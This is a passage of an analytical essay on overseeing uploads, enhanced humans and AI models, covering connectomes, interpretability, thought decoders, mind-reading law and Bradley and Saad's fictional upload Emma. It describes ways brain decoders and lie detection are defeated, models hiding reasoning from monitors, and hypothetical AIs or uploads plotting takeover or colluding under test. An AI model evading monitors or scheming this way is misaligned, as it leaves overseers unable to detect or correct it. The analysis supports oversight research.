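Maps have become much larger since then. In October 2024 FlyWire, a project based at Princeton, published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. In September 2026 a team led from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus published a map of the male fly's central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that this map has over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier map, and 125 million synapses. It includes the nerve cord through which the brain controls the legs and wings. The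 largest dense map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains some 120,000 neurons. A similar sample of human cortex contains about 16,000, and people had fully checked 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

A whole human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of it would fill 2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes. They also estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the real figure today would be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. But software is quickly reducing the labour involved, so today's price is a poor guide to what an upload would cost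 in twenty years.

A wiring map can explain some functions very well. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) gives the example of a ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as a compass. The connections make a patch of activity travel round the ring as the fly turns, so researchers can work out the ring's function from its wiring. But flies have very similar brains, and their wiring largely fixes what each part does. In the mammalian cortex, what each part does depends much more on learning. A map of the scientist's cortex would therefore explain less than a map of a fly's brain does, unless it also captured how strong each connection had become over a lifetime.

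### Running the maps

An upload is a simulation run from a map of a brain, and the first attempts have been cruder than some publicity suggested. Mineault describes a minimal version from 2024, in which Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole brain of a female fly. They gave every neuron the same properties, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and multiplied all the strengths by a single constant found by trial and error. Even so, the simulation correctly predicted how parts of the fly's brain respond during feeding and grooming.

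In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly brain to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company said the emulation had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* (2026), and its video showed the virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) objects that the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to switch them on. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed with the critics, accepting that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting the term "digital twin", as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports.

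The sphinx in that title is an experiment that a group at the University of Washington put online about two weeks after Eon's announcement. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues attached the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly. They trained a separate network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked very much like a real one. The experiment taught them nothing about either animal, but it showed that a model can behave realistically with the wrong brain if flexible enough software connects the brain to the body. Several fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026 have a similar weakness. Mineault mentions one that played the video game Beat Saber. The demonstration's maker said that it had learned a single track, didn't carry over to others and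 made little use of what the fly saw.

This matters for oversight because an upload of the scientist would probably include trained software to fill gaps in the scan. If the upload talked like the scientist and remembered the right birthdays, that would be some evidence that it was a good copy, but the trained software might be producing some of that behavior. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, argues that the proper test is whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the living animal's. Researchers could run that test on a worm or a fly within a few years, but not on a human, because nobody can record what the scientist's neurons were doing before the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its function, and then to apply those rules to larger brains. An overseer of the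 first human upload would have to trust that the rules also held for human brains.

### An upload nobody can explain

If they do carry over and the upload is faithful, the overseer can read every number in it. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each simulated mouse neuron. At that rate, one snapshot of a human upload would take between 1.3 and 2.6 petabytes, which a large data centre could easily store. The upload would have nearly all the advantages on Olah's list. Engineers could record every neuron for as long as they liked, run the same moment twice, or switch off one cell to see what changed.

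Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far this kind of access would get a neuroscientist. They chose the 1970s processor of the Atari games console because engineers understand it completely and can check whether an analysis is right. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and used these to build a simulator that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second. Jonas and Kording ran three games on it (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) and analysed the results with the standard methods of neuroscience.

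Jonas and Kording first imitated brain damage by removing one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered to some games and not to others. A researcher might wrongly conclude that one of these was specific to *Donkey Kong*, when it really did some small general job, such as helping to add two numbers. Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors whose activity rose and fell with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found some with a strong relationship, just as neuroscientists find neurons that respond to light, but they knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness.

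Their other analyses also explained little about how the chip worked. The average activity in each region of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method that searched all the transistors together for common patterns correctly found signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. This was still much less than an electrical engineering student could explain. Jonas and Kording concluded that their results "stayed well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding".

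Jonas and Kording are careful about how much their study implies for brains. A processor does one thing after another very fast, whereas a brain does many things slowly at the same time. Evolution also works differently from the small team that designed the chip. They recorded only the start of each game, and they expected newer methods to do somewhat better. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it never behaves randomly. The study is strongest as evidence against the idea that a complete recording would be enough to understand a system, because Jonas and Kording had one.

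Engineers understand a chip because other engineers designed it and documented how it works. No such documentation exists for a brain, and nobody can write it for a language model either, although the model's developer at least has its code and training text. An upload's overseer would have the uploaded person's life story, which covers only a little of what shaped the brain. The overseer's best hope might be to borrow methods from AI research. Searching for features in a neural network requires a complete recording of its activity and a huge number of examples. Neuroscientists can't get these from a living person, but any upload could supply them.

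### Decoding thoughts

An overseer might be able to read some of a brain's thoughts without explaining how the brain works, by learning which patterns of activity go with which words. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin did this without surgery, using functional MRI, which measures blood flow in the brain. Three volunteers each spent about 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories. For each volunteer, the researchers then built a model that predicted how that person's brain would respond to a given sequence of words.

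To decode a new recording, they ran this process in reverse. A language model generated several possible next words, the brain model predicted the response to each resulting sequence, and the program kept the sequences whose predicted responses best matched the scan. The output was more often a paraphrase than a transcript. When one volunteer heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started to learn to drive. At 72% to 82% of time points, the decoder's output was closer in meaning to the real story than expected by chance. The decoder also worked to some extent when volunteers silently told themselves a story or watched films without sound.

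Tang and colleagues also tested whether their method would work on someone who didn't cooperate. A decoder trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance on a new volunteer. Volunteers could also spoil the output of a decoder trained on their own brain by naming animals in their head or telling themselves a different story while a story played. The protection has weakened since 2023. In 2025 Tang and Huth adapted a decoder to new people with only about an hour of scanning, which the newcomers could spend watching silent films, though they still had to lie still and pay attention.

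Implanted electrodes get closer to the neurons and give faster results. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported on four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, including the movements of speech. The team had been decoding the participants' attempts to speak, and found that it could also decode sentences they only imagined saying. It did this in real time, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with an accuracy of up to 74%. The decoder also picked up some of the counting when participants counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to use inner speech.

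This alarmed the researchers enough that they built in two protections. The first was a password: the system decoded nothing until the participant imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised with more than 98% accuracy. The second was to retrain the decoder to ignore inner speech and respond only to attempts to speak. An overseer would want to leave out both protections, subject to any right the person has to refuse. Even without them, the system would pick up only what the person put into words, and only from the one brain region near the electrodes. It could recover little from someone who planned in pictures or mathematics.

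The Texas decoder relies on a language model to propose likely sentences, so it works best on thoughts that resemble things people usually say. This limitation matters more for an enhanced person, because someone with an IQ of 205 might well have thoughts that no language model would propose. Nobody has scanned such a person, so this is speculation, but it suggests that decoders trained on ordinary brains will become less reliable for the most intelligent people.

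### Reasons a human mind may be easier to read

A brain may still be easier to interpret than Olah's list implies, because people's brains have much the same layout. The visual cortex is at the back of everyone's head and the language areas are usually on the left, so neuroscientists know roughly where to look in a new patient. In an artificial network, a given function can end up in any part, and it may end up somewhere else if the developer retrains the same design from a different random start. Brains also rearrange themselves slowly. A neuron keeps its long connections for life, and people who recover from a stroke do so largely by using tissue close to the damage. If doctors put electrodes in the circuits that produce fear, a patient could perhaps learn to feel less afraid, but probably couldn't hide the fear by moving it to another part of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic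 about explaining networks, but they allow that strong modularity of this kind might make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

Researchers have also linked patterns of human brain activity to pain, fear, faces and words, over thousands of sessions in which volunteers reported what they felt or perceived while their brains were recorded. The scientist in the suspected plot could have spent some weeks in a scanner before the upload, lying and telling the truth on request, which would give an overseer a reference for interpreting the copy's states. Nobody can make such a reference for a language model, because its reports about its own states are much less trustworthy.

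People's brains are most alike at the scale of large regions, but a thought, such as a plot, depends on finer detail. Tang's first decoder failed on new volunteers because that detail differs from person to person. Attempts at lie detection have met similar trouble. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used functional MRI to detect whether volunteers were concealing a date they recognised, and it was right every time. When they taught volunteers to make tiny, invisible movements of a finger or toe on seeing certain other dates, accuracy fell to 33%. A superintelligence would not need to be taught such a countermeasure. The layout that human brains share would also stop helping if engineers enhanced an upload by rewiring it.

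Overseers of engineered AI now depend heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. If that continues, developers will have to rely more on the numbers inside the network, which they can record in full but only partly explain. An upload's overseer would have the same difficulty, though the general layout of the mind would be familiar. It isn't yet clear whether an upload or an engineered AI would be easier to read. An enhanced person would clearly be the hardest, because recordings of their brain capture so little.

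### Looking inside the suspect

If the suspect is the engineered AI, the overseer can start investigating at once. The developer can find the odd messages in its logs and run the network again on the same input to reproduce the computation that led to them. Researchers can look for features related to deception or to acquiring computing power, suppress them and see whether the messages change. This might produce a clear answer. If the researchers found nothing, the overseer would know only that they had not detected any pattern they knew how to look for, and would have to keep treating the AI as a suspect.

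The technicians can also rerun the moment in the upload if they saved its state just beforehand. They can compare the upload's activity with any recordings the scientist made before the scan and check whether the patterns that went with lying appear again. If they do, the upload may be hiding a plan to seize control, or it may be embarrassed about something it wrote to a former colleague. Both would look much like ordinary lying in a scanner, and nobody has comparison recordings of a person secretly planning to take over the world.

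An enhanced person has no log or saved state to inspect. If the suspect agreed, the overseer could scan their brain for an hour or more, build a decoder and ask questions, but the suspect could defeat the decoder by reciting the names of animals. An implant would give faster data from about a thousand neurons, but only if the suspect already had one in a useful place. The overseer would learn more from emails, bank records and receipts for the computing power.

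## Obtaining permission to monitor an enhanced person

An overseer who wants to read an enhanced person's brain must get permission or use force. Nobody has yet had to ask a person with superhuman abilities for such permission. The nearest precedent is in China, where a scientist edited the genes of three children before birth. Bioethicists have since argued about who may examine the children and who should decide.

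### The three edited children

He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilised the women's eggs in the laboratory and injected them with CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. They targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people naturally have broken copies of this gene and resist infection, and the team wanted to give the children the same resistance. Twin girls, known publicly as Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018, and a third girl, Amy, was born later.

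The experiment only partly worked. He Jiankui's data showed that the tool had broken both of Nana's copies of CCR5 but only one of Lulu's, so Lulu can probably still catch HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to protect people from the virus, but Di Zhang, a bioethicist at Peking Union Medical College, has pointed out that outdated rules shut people with HIV out of fertility treatment in China, which made the experiment look like a solution to the couples.

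The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, and that December a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The girls still carry the edits in cells throughout their bodies and may pass them on to their children. Thompson (2019), in *How Should “CRISPRed” Babies Be Monitored Over Their Life Course*, mentions the option of reversing an edit in some of a person's cells, or in the cells of their offspring, but nobody knows how to do it throughout a grown body. A developer can withdraw a faulty AI model and bring back the previous version, whereas the most anyone could do for the girls was watch for harm and treat it.

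### A plan to watch them

In early 2022, as He Jiankui's release approached, two prominent Chinese bioethicists sent the government a plan for the gene-edited children. Lei Ruipeng, of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and Qiu Renzong, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a centre with its own funds to study and care for them. According to the South China Morning Post's *Scientists call for China to protect world's first gene-edited babies*, the plan included regular checks of each girl's whole genome and special treatment for any disease that the editing caused. He Jiankui would be mainly responsible for the girls' welfare, but would share that responsibility with their parents, his former university and the government. The Global Times reported that the parents would tell the girls about the editing after they turned 18, with help from genetics professionals.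 If the girls later became pregnant, doctors would test the embryos if the girls consented.

Qiu defended the regular checks by asking how anyone could otherwise detect damage from gene editing. Editing often changes the wrong stretch of DNA and can do damage even at the right one, and a girl could pass that damage to her descendants.

Thompson had already argued for following every edited person through life, with special attention at puberty, when changes in egg or sperm cells could affect later generations. She wanted an international database to collect anonymised data on every such child, with mandatory reporting. She also wanted doctors to ensure that people consented to monitoring, which conflicts with mandatory reporting if a family refuses.

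Many scientists worried that Lei and Qiu's plan would put the children under unnecessary surveillance (Mallapaty, 2022, *How to protect the first ‘CRISPR babies’ prompts ethical debate*). Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist at Dalhousie University, would have preferred doctors who focused on the girls' well-being, because a doctor owes a patient confidentiality and a research centre has its own interests. The German biochemist Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker wanted any further experiments to wait until the girls could understand their situation and decide for themselves.

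*The Ethics of Protecting 'CRISPR Babies'* (2022), from the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice, summarises an online discussion of the plan that the University of Kent held in March 2022. Sarah Chan, a bioethicist at Edinburgh, noted that naturally conceived babies can also carry mutations and nobody puts them under surveillance, and she asked for whose benefit the edited girls should be treated differently. Lei and Qiu had appealed partly to the welfare of future generations, and Chan thought this could harm the three people who already existed. She also thought that experts should not decide what happens to people without involving them.

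Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, feared that girls who had already been used to demonstrate a technique would be used again to demonstrate ethical responsibility. He thought outsiders could share responsibility for the girls only if the families invited them to.

The two biologists among the critics were more relaxed about monitoring. Robin Lovell-Badge, of the Francis Crick Institute, objected to Lei and Qiu's phrase "genetic mayhem" because some people are born with CCR5 mutations. He favoured careful monitoring that did not intrude on the girls' lives. Helen O'Neill, of University College London, saw little scientific value in a special programme but thought monitoring could be easy, using a home saliva kit and an app through which parents asked their children questions. Lovell-Badge warned that a single sample could mislead, because CRISPR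 may change some cells and miss others.

Lei, who was present, called the plan a first attempt and said she wanted to give the girls a fair chance of a good life. She still thought that editing an embryo called for extra precaution because nobody could foresee the effects. The other panellists rejected the idea that edited genes alone justify special protection.

Another speaker, Jay Johnson, showed how much consent matters. He has HIV, and in 2010 he joined an early trial in which researchers removed some of his cells, disabled CCR5 in them and returned them to his blood. Doctors followed him for ten years, and he found the appointments "very short and sweet". He had chosen the trial as an adult, and he trusted the staff. The same blood tests could feel like surveillance to a girl who had not chosen any of this.

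The critics had the better case about the three girls, who endanger nobody. Their arguments apply only partly to an enhanced person suspected of planning to seize control. An overseer could give Chan a much stronger answer about who would benefit from the monitoring, because everyone else would. But the suspect would have less reason to cooperate than a patient having a check-up, because the suspect would gain nothing from it.

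### What became of the children

Very little about the girls' health has become public. Lovell-Badge told the Kent meeting that nobody had published follow-up data or independently checked the original results. The main account of their health comes from He Jiankui, who went to prison for creating them. Zimmer (2026) reports that he called them three "healthy, beautiful babies" in a January interview, but that nobody has ever evaluated them independently.

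The families have reasons to avoid attention. Ryan Ferrell, a consultant who worked with He Jiankui's team, said that people with HIV in China risk losing their jobs and have trouble getting ordinary medical care, so the parents had reason to fear even a simple clinic visit. Ferrell thought they would welcome a sympathetic and independent medical team. The anthropologist Eben Kirksey said that He Jiankui had offered to insure the children for their first 18 years, but that insurers refused because the babies were premature.

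Follow-up therefore depends on whether the families want it, and any government that forced it on them would face the objections Chan and Hurlbut raised. For an enhanced person, this dependence becomes a bigger problem with time. Benson-Tilsen's preferred enhancement method starts with an embryo, so the parents would sign any monitoring agreement. Their authority would end when the child grew up, around the time the child's abilities started to matter to an overseer. A person with an IQ of 205 might then refuse further tests, and the law would treat that refusal like anyone else's.

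### Embryo editing in 2026

Companies are again trying to edit embryos, though none has announced a pregnancy. Lucas Harrington's Preventive studies whether newer tools could safely correct serious inherited diseases. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a report that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Its rival Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie co-founded, stopped work at the end of 2025 after the founders fell out, according to Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. In March 2026 Tie launched Origin Genomics, which says it focuses solely on research and promises to work only in the United States.

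The technique has improved since 2018. In June 2026 Dieter Egli and his colleagues at Columbia University reported editing two genes in human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They found none of the extensive damage that CRISPR had caused in their earlier work. Some embryos were still mosaics, with the change in only some of their cells. Egli thinks editors could perhaps change three to five genes in one embryo. Intelligence depends on a very large number of genes, so this would be far too few to produce the kind of enhanced person Benson-Tilsen describes.

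Mosaic embryos, whose cells don't all carry the same edit, are also hard to check. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo, and those may carry the right edit while others carry a wrong one. In 2020 the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it hard to imagine any test that could confirm the edit in every cell before pregnancy. Some harm might appear only after birth, and doctors would have to examine the child to find it.

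None of the published plans deals seriously with those examinations. Origin's launch statement covers the accuracy of editing, mosaics and unintended changes, but not the care of any children, which is understandable while the company does only research. Follow-up is stricter in ordinary gene therapy. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* describes one trial in which doctors will follow participants for 15 years under guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration. But for about a decade Congress has barred that agency from considering trials that involve edited embryos. The ban prevents such pregnancies in the United States, but it also means no regulator there can write rules for follow-up. If a company started a pregnancy in a country with looser rules, the child might grow up with no more oversight than Lulu and Nana have had.

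### The law on reading minds

Genetic and blood tests reveal information about a person's body. An overseer who suspects a plot wants to know the person's thoughts, which courts protect more strongly.

India's Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, in 2010. Police had been using polygraphs, narcoanalysis and brain tests on people who objected. In narcoanalysis, a doctor injects a drug to make a suspect talk. The brain tests recorded electrical responses to words or pictures connected with a crime, on the theory that a guilty person's brain would recognise them. In 2008 a court in Pune had sentenced a woman to life imprisonment for murder, relying partly on one of these brain tests.

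The Supreme Court ruled that the police may not force any of these techniques on anyone, in a criminal investigation or otherwise. It reasoned that the results reveal what a person knows, much as a spoken answer would, so forcing someone to undergo the techniques breaches the right against self-incrimination. It also held that a forced intrusion into a person's mind violates personal liberty. The judges rejected the state's argument that public interest could justify exceptions. A suspect may volunteer if they have a lawyer and give consent before a magistrate. Even then, prosecutors can't use the results as evidence, though they can use evidence the results lead them to, such as a hidden weapon. In 2025 the court applied this rule when it overturned a lower court's approval of a police plan to use narcoanalysis on everyone accused in a case.

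A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, then bought a headset that records brain waves from the American company Emotiv. He found that the company kept his recordings on its servers and that he could not export them without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The judges also objected to the company's use of customers' anonymised recordings for research without specific consent. The court did not rule on whether a government could read a suspect's brain for public safety. The amendment leaves the conditions for using such technology to ordinary legislation, so Chile's Congress could try to write an exception for public safety, which the courts would have to judge.

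UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for informed consent, protection of mental privacy, and particular caution about devices for children and employers' monitoring of workers' brains. It isn't binding, so a government could make an exception for public safety without breaking any treaty obligation to UNESCO.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds most governments. It allows them to interfere with privacy if they do so lawfully and not arbitrarily, but it does not allow them to suspend freedom of thought, even in an emergency. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued in 2021 that freedom of thought includes a right not to reveal one's thoughts. If he is right, a compelled brain scan would be unlawful however dangerous the suspect, but if reading thoughts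 only invades privacy, a government could justify a scan with strong enough reasons. No international court has settled which view is correct.

Since 2024, American states have passed laws on neural data that govern how companies treat their customers. Colorado requires companies to get consent before processing neural data, though its definition covers only data that a company uses or means to use to identify someone. California lets consumers limit what companies do with such data. Connecticut added neural data to its list of sensitive information in a law that took effect in July 2026. These laws would stop the maker of an implant from quietly selling its recordings, but they don't regulate the police, and they let companies comply with warrants and subpoenas. An enhanced person who bought a commercial implant might therefore have less protection from the government than from the manufacturer.

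American constitutional law offers more protection, but less to people the government doesn't plan to prosecute. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed police to take a suspect's blood by force, but suggested that a test that seeks to establish guilt from a person's bodily reactions may amount to forced testimony. The right against self-incrimination protects people only from the use of their testimony in a prosecution. Since 1972 the court has allowed the government to compel testimony if it promises not to use that testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. An overseer who cared more about stopping a plot than convicting the plotter could make that promise. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a compelled brain scan, and a judge would still have to find the search reasonable. Surgery to insert electrodes would almost certainly fail that test. In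 1985 the court refused to let Virginia remove a bullet from a robbery suspect's chest under general anaesthetic, partly because prosecutors had plenty of other evidence.

### Monitoring without asking

None of these laws protects an AI model, so its developer can inspect and test it without its consent or a warrant. Privacy law does limit the developer, but it does so to protect the customers whose conversations appear in the logs.

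The law is much less clear about uploads. California law would treat recordings of the scientist's brain from before the scan as neural data, because the scientist was then a living consumer. It probably does not cover readings from the upload, since a consumer must be a natural person. An overseer might therefore need permission to open the scientist's earlier recordings but not to record every neuron in the copy. A legislature that recognised uploads as persons would have to remove this difference, because the copy's thoughts are as private as the original's were.

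Monitoring an AI model is easier to justify, both morally and legally, than monitoring a person. If a model can be wronged, constant inspection might wrong it, though a model that has never had a private life may not miss one as a person would. Developers still have a good reason to continue, because they can't yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one without inspecting it.

### Evidence that would justify compulsion

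The best argument for compelling an enhanced person to undergo inspection comes from public health. In England a magistrate can order someone who may have a dangerous infection to undergo a medical examination, or even to stay in hospital, without any suspicion of a crime. Someone secretly planning to seize control of a country could do more harm than a person with tuberculosis. But a tuberculosis test detects bacteria, works on an unwilling patient and doesn't intrude on the patient's thoughts. A brain decoder has to read the suspect's thoughts, and the suspect can spoil the reading by thinking about something else.

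The inspection should come after ordinary evidence has narrowed the list of suspects. Suppose a brain test flags nine out of ten plotters but also one out of ten innocent people. If an overseer uses it on 10,000 enhanced people, ten of whom are plotting, it flags nine plotters and 999 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a plotter. If detectives first narrow the group to twenty people, including all ten plotters, the test still flags nine plotters but only one innocent person.

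The test would do much worse against a superintelligence that tried to beat it. A lie detector that used brain scans caught only a third of volunteers who had learned to defeat it. If the test caught only a third of plotters, a suspect who passed would be only slightly less suspicious than before, and releasing suspects because they had passed would be a serious mistake. Routine screening of every enhanced person is therefore hard to defend, even for someone who thinks the danger justifies the intrusion.

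American wiretap law is a reasonable model for the remaining cases. A judge may approve a wiretap only if there is probable cause to suspect a serious crime and ordinary methods have failed or appear unlikely to succeed or too dangerous to try. A compelled scan should meet at least that standard, and the judge should also require that the test work on someone who resists it, which would currently rule out nearly every case.

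In the suspected plot, the odd messages and purchases might persuade a judge to let the police see bank records and the contents of the rented machines, though this isn't certain, since buying computing power is legal. They would not come close to justifying a compelled scan. If the police then found software for breaking into power stations and messages arranging a date, the case for a scan would be far stronger, but they would already have enough evidence to arrest the suspect and seize the machines. A scan would be worth fighting for in court only if the police knew an attack was coming and could not find out where, and in India the Selvi ruling would forbid it even then.

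## Testing and training an upload before release

Software supplies everything an upload sees and hears, so an overseer could put it in a false world, watch what it did there, alter its mind and start again. No court would allow such tests on an enhanced person, but AI developers already do much of this to language models. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that doing the same to a mind built from human brains could easily wrong it in ten ways, and that developers should hold off until they have found a way to avoid or justify all ten.

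### Emma

Their story takes place in 2080. After a series of AI disasters in the 2030s, governments banned any AI more advanced than the fictional GPT-7. The ban doesn't cover brain emulation, so a non-profit called OpenMind tries that. It scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and sets many of the emulation's parameters to averages across them. The result, Emma, is not a copy of any one person, and in the story nobody can yet upload an individual.

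At first Emma's mind has almost no coherence. After processing equal to several million years of brain activity, she resembles someone who is dreaming or psychotic, and after roughly another million she can think clearly. She then passes an intelligence threshold that triggers safety rules, and OpenMind starts to test and train her:

- Engineers secretly place her in virtual situations that set her values against humanity's interests. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again.
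- They often trick her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and then offer her fake chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies.
- They erase her memory regularly even when she behaves well, so that she has no time to form a plan against them.
- When they flag a pattern of thought as a problem, an automated process removes it. Part of the method is to make her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has the unwanted thought, until she stops having it.
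- Once her goals hold up in ordinary conditions, the engineers put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. Her goals give way at first, so they adjust her further until the problem has mostly gone.
- They give her a strong aversion to copying herself and to reflecting on her own values.

OpenMind also wants her to be productive, so it rolls her back to rested states instead of letting her sleep. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just napped and returned from a holiday.

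The stage in which OpenMind controls Emma's goals lasts about 10 million years as she experiences it, but just under two calendar years. She is therefore running about five million times faster than a human brain, living through two months every second and an eighty-year life in about eight minutes. No engineer could keep up, and in the story most of the work is automated.

A computer could hardly run a single mind that fast. It would have to simulate each millisecond of brain activity in a fifth of a nanosecond, the time light takes to travel six centimetres. Bradley and Saad mention a simulation of a network the size of the human cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. But OpenMind could reach the same total with 100,000 copies, each running fifty times faster than a brain. Emma's 10 million years would then be divided among many separate lives. Even in the story,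 she can't go much beyond a hundred subjective years without a reset, so she must have had roughly 100,000 resets.

OpenMind next lets customers use Emma through a monitored interface. Meanwhile, it places many copies of her in closed virtual worlds, where they meet one another and get apparent chances to collude, overthrow humanity or inform on other copies. This testing lasts about 10 billion subjective years, or 125 million eighty-year lifetimes. Then OpenMind releases her for general use and prepares special versions for armies and totalitarian governments.

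Bradley and Saad chose these steps because confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals are standard in existing plans for aligning AI. They don't predict that anyone will treat an emulation exactly like this.

### The ten wrongs

Bradley and Saad base their case against OpenMind on ordinary moral judgements. Emma's mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult, and in the story there is strong scientific evidence that she is conscious. The two therefore ask whether each thing OpenMind does would be wrong if someone did it to a human.

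Inspecting Emma involves wrongful surveillance. OpenMind constantly monitors her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge, to learn how she thinks when she believes she is alone. Bradley and Saad compare her to a citizen of a futuristic totalitarian state. They add that her later consent would not justify the surveillance if OpenMind obtained it by deceiving her and altering her mind.

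Testing Emma involves wrongfully deceiving her. She could work out that she was in a laboratory and behave well until her release, even if she didn't share OpenMind's aims. To learn how she would act outside, OpenMind has to make her believe she is already there. Testing also wrongfully makes her suffer, since she grieves for people who never existed. The fear that OpenMind uses in training adds to this, as does the risk of selling her to cruel customers.

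Bradley and Saad describe two further wrongs in how OpenMind shapes Emma's mind. The first is "brainwashing". If Emma comes to think that people shouldn't dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. The second is "stunting", or limiting her abilities. Engineers undo her gains whenever she improves faster than the company's schedule allows, and they preemptively impair her capacity to seek power.

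OpenMind keeps the upload under control by wrongfully confining her and deleting whole copies of her. When the company tells her what she is, she says she would rather leave, but security measures stop her from escaping. The company can't easily plead self-defence, because many of the copies it deleted were too confused to threaten anyone, and it knowingly created the danger that later ones might pose.

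The remaining wrongs come from making and using Emma. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, knowing what it will do to her (wrongful creation). It sells her work without paying her or getting her free consent (exploitation), and gives her no vote, property or say in the rules she lives under (disenfranchisement).

OpenMind could address these last wrongs without giving up any safety test. It could pay her, for example, though Bradley and Saad doubt that pay would be fair when she can't look for other work or easily spend the money. It could also refuse to sell her to dictators. Bradley and Saad think deception, surveillance and brainwashing are much harder to remove, because current alignment practice seems to depend on them. Suffering is an intermediate case. Engineers could watch for brain states that accompany pain in people and steer her away from them, but her brain spends millions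 of years in states that no human brain has ever been in, so neuroscience may not apply. OpenMind also has more reason to stop her from appearing to suffer than to prevent the suffering itself.

Bradley and Saad add an eleventh demand, the moral meta-challenge, which requires OpenMind to show that the list omits no serious wrongs. Emma might undergo what they call alien harms, kinds of suffering that no human can have or imagine, just as bats presumably have sensations that people can't imagine. Taken literally, this demand is too strong, because nobody, including parents and doctors, can prove that no unknown harm exists. It works better as a reason to be more cautious the further a mind departs from the human pattern. A faithful upload of one scientist would start close to that pattern and move away from it with each adjustment.

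### Defences of OpenMind

OpenMind might say that it would never have created Emma without safety testing, and that her life is good for her overall. It could even give her large amounts of pleasure to make sure of that. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a version of this reply hedonic offsetting. Bradley and Saad answer that offsetting probably wouldn't happen, since most shoppers buy cheap meat from animals whose suffering nobody has offset. They also borrow Schwitzgebel's example that he couldn't justify punching a colleague in the nose by having once supported her pay rise. Pleasure given to a later copy also doesn't benefit the earlier copies that OpenMind deleted.

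The point about deleted copies is the most damaging, because even a generous company couldn't avoid it. The example of the punch is less convincing, because the colleague, unlike Emma, would have existed anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether someone with a life worth living can complain about the conditions of their creation. The scientist in the suspected plot has a stronger complaint than Emma. If the upload is a continuation of the scientist, the company tested a person who already had a life.

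OpenMind might also say that the alternative is worse, because a less scrupulous rival might get there first or an unaligned emulation might take over the world. Bradley and Saad reply that people have often justified atrocities against outsiders by appealing to the good of their own group. They also point out that the argument about rivals helps create the race it describes, since every company can use it.

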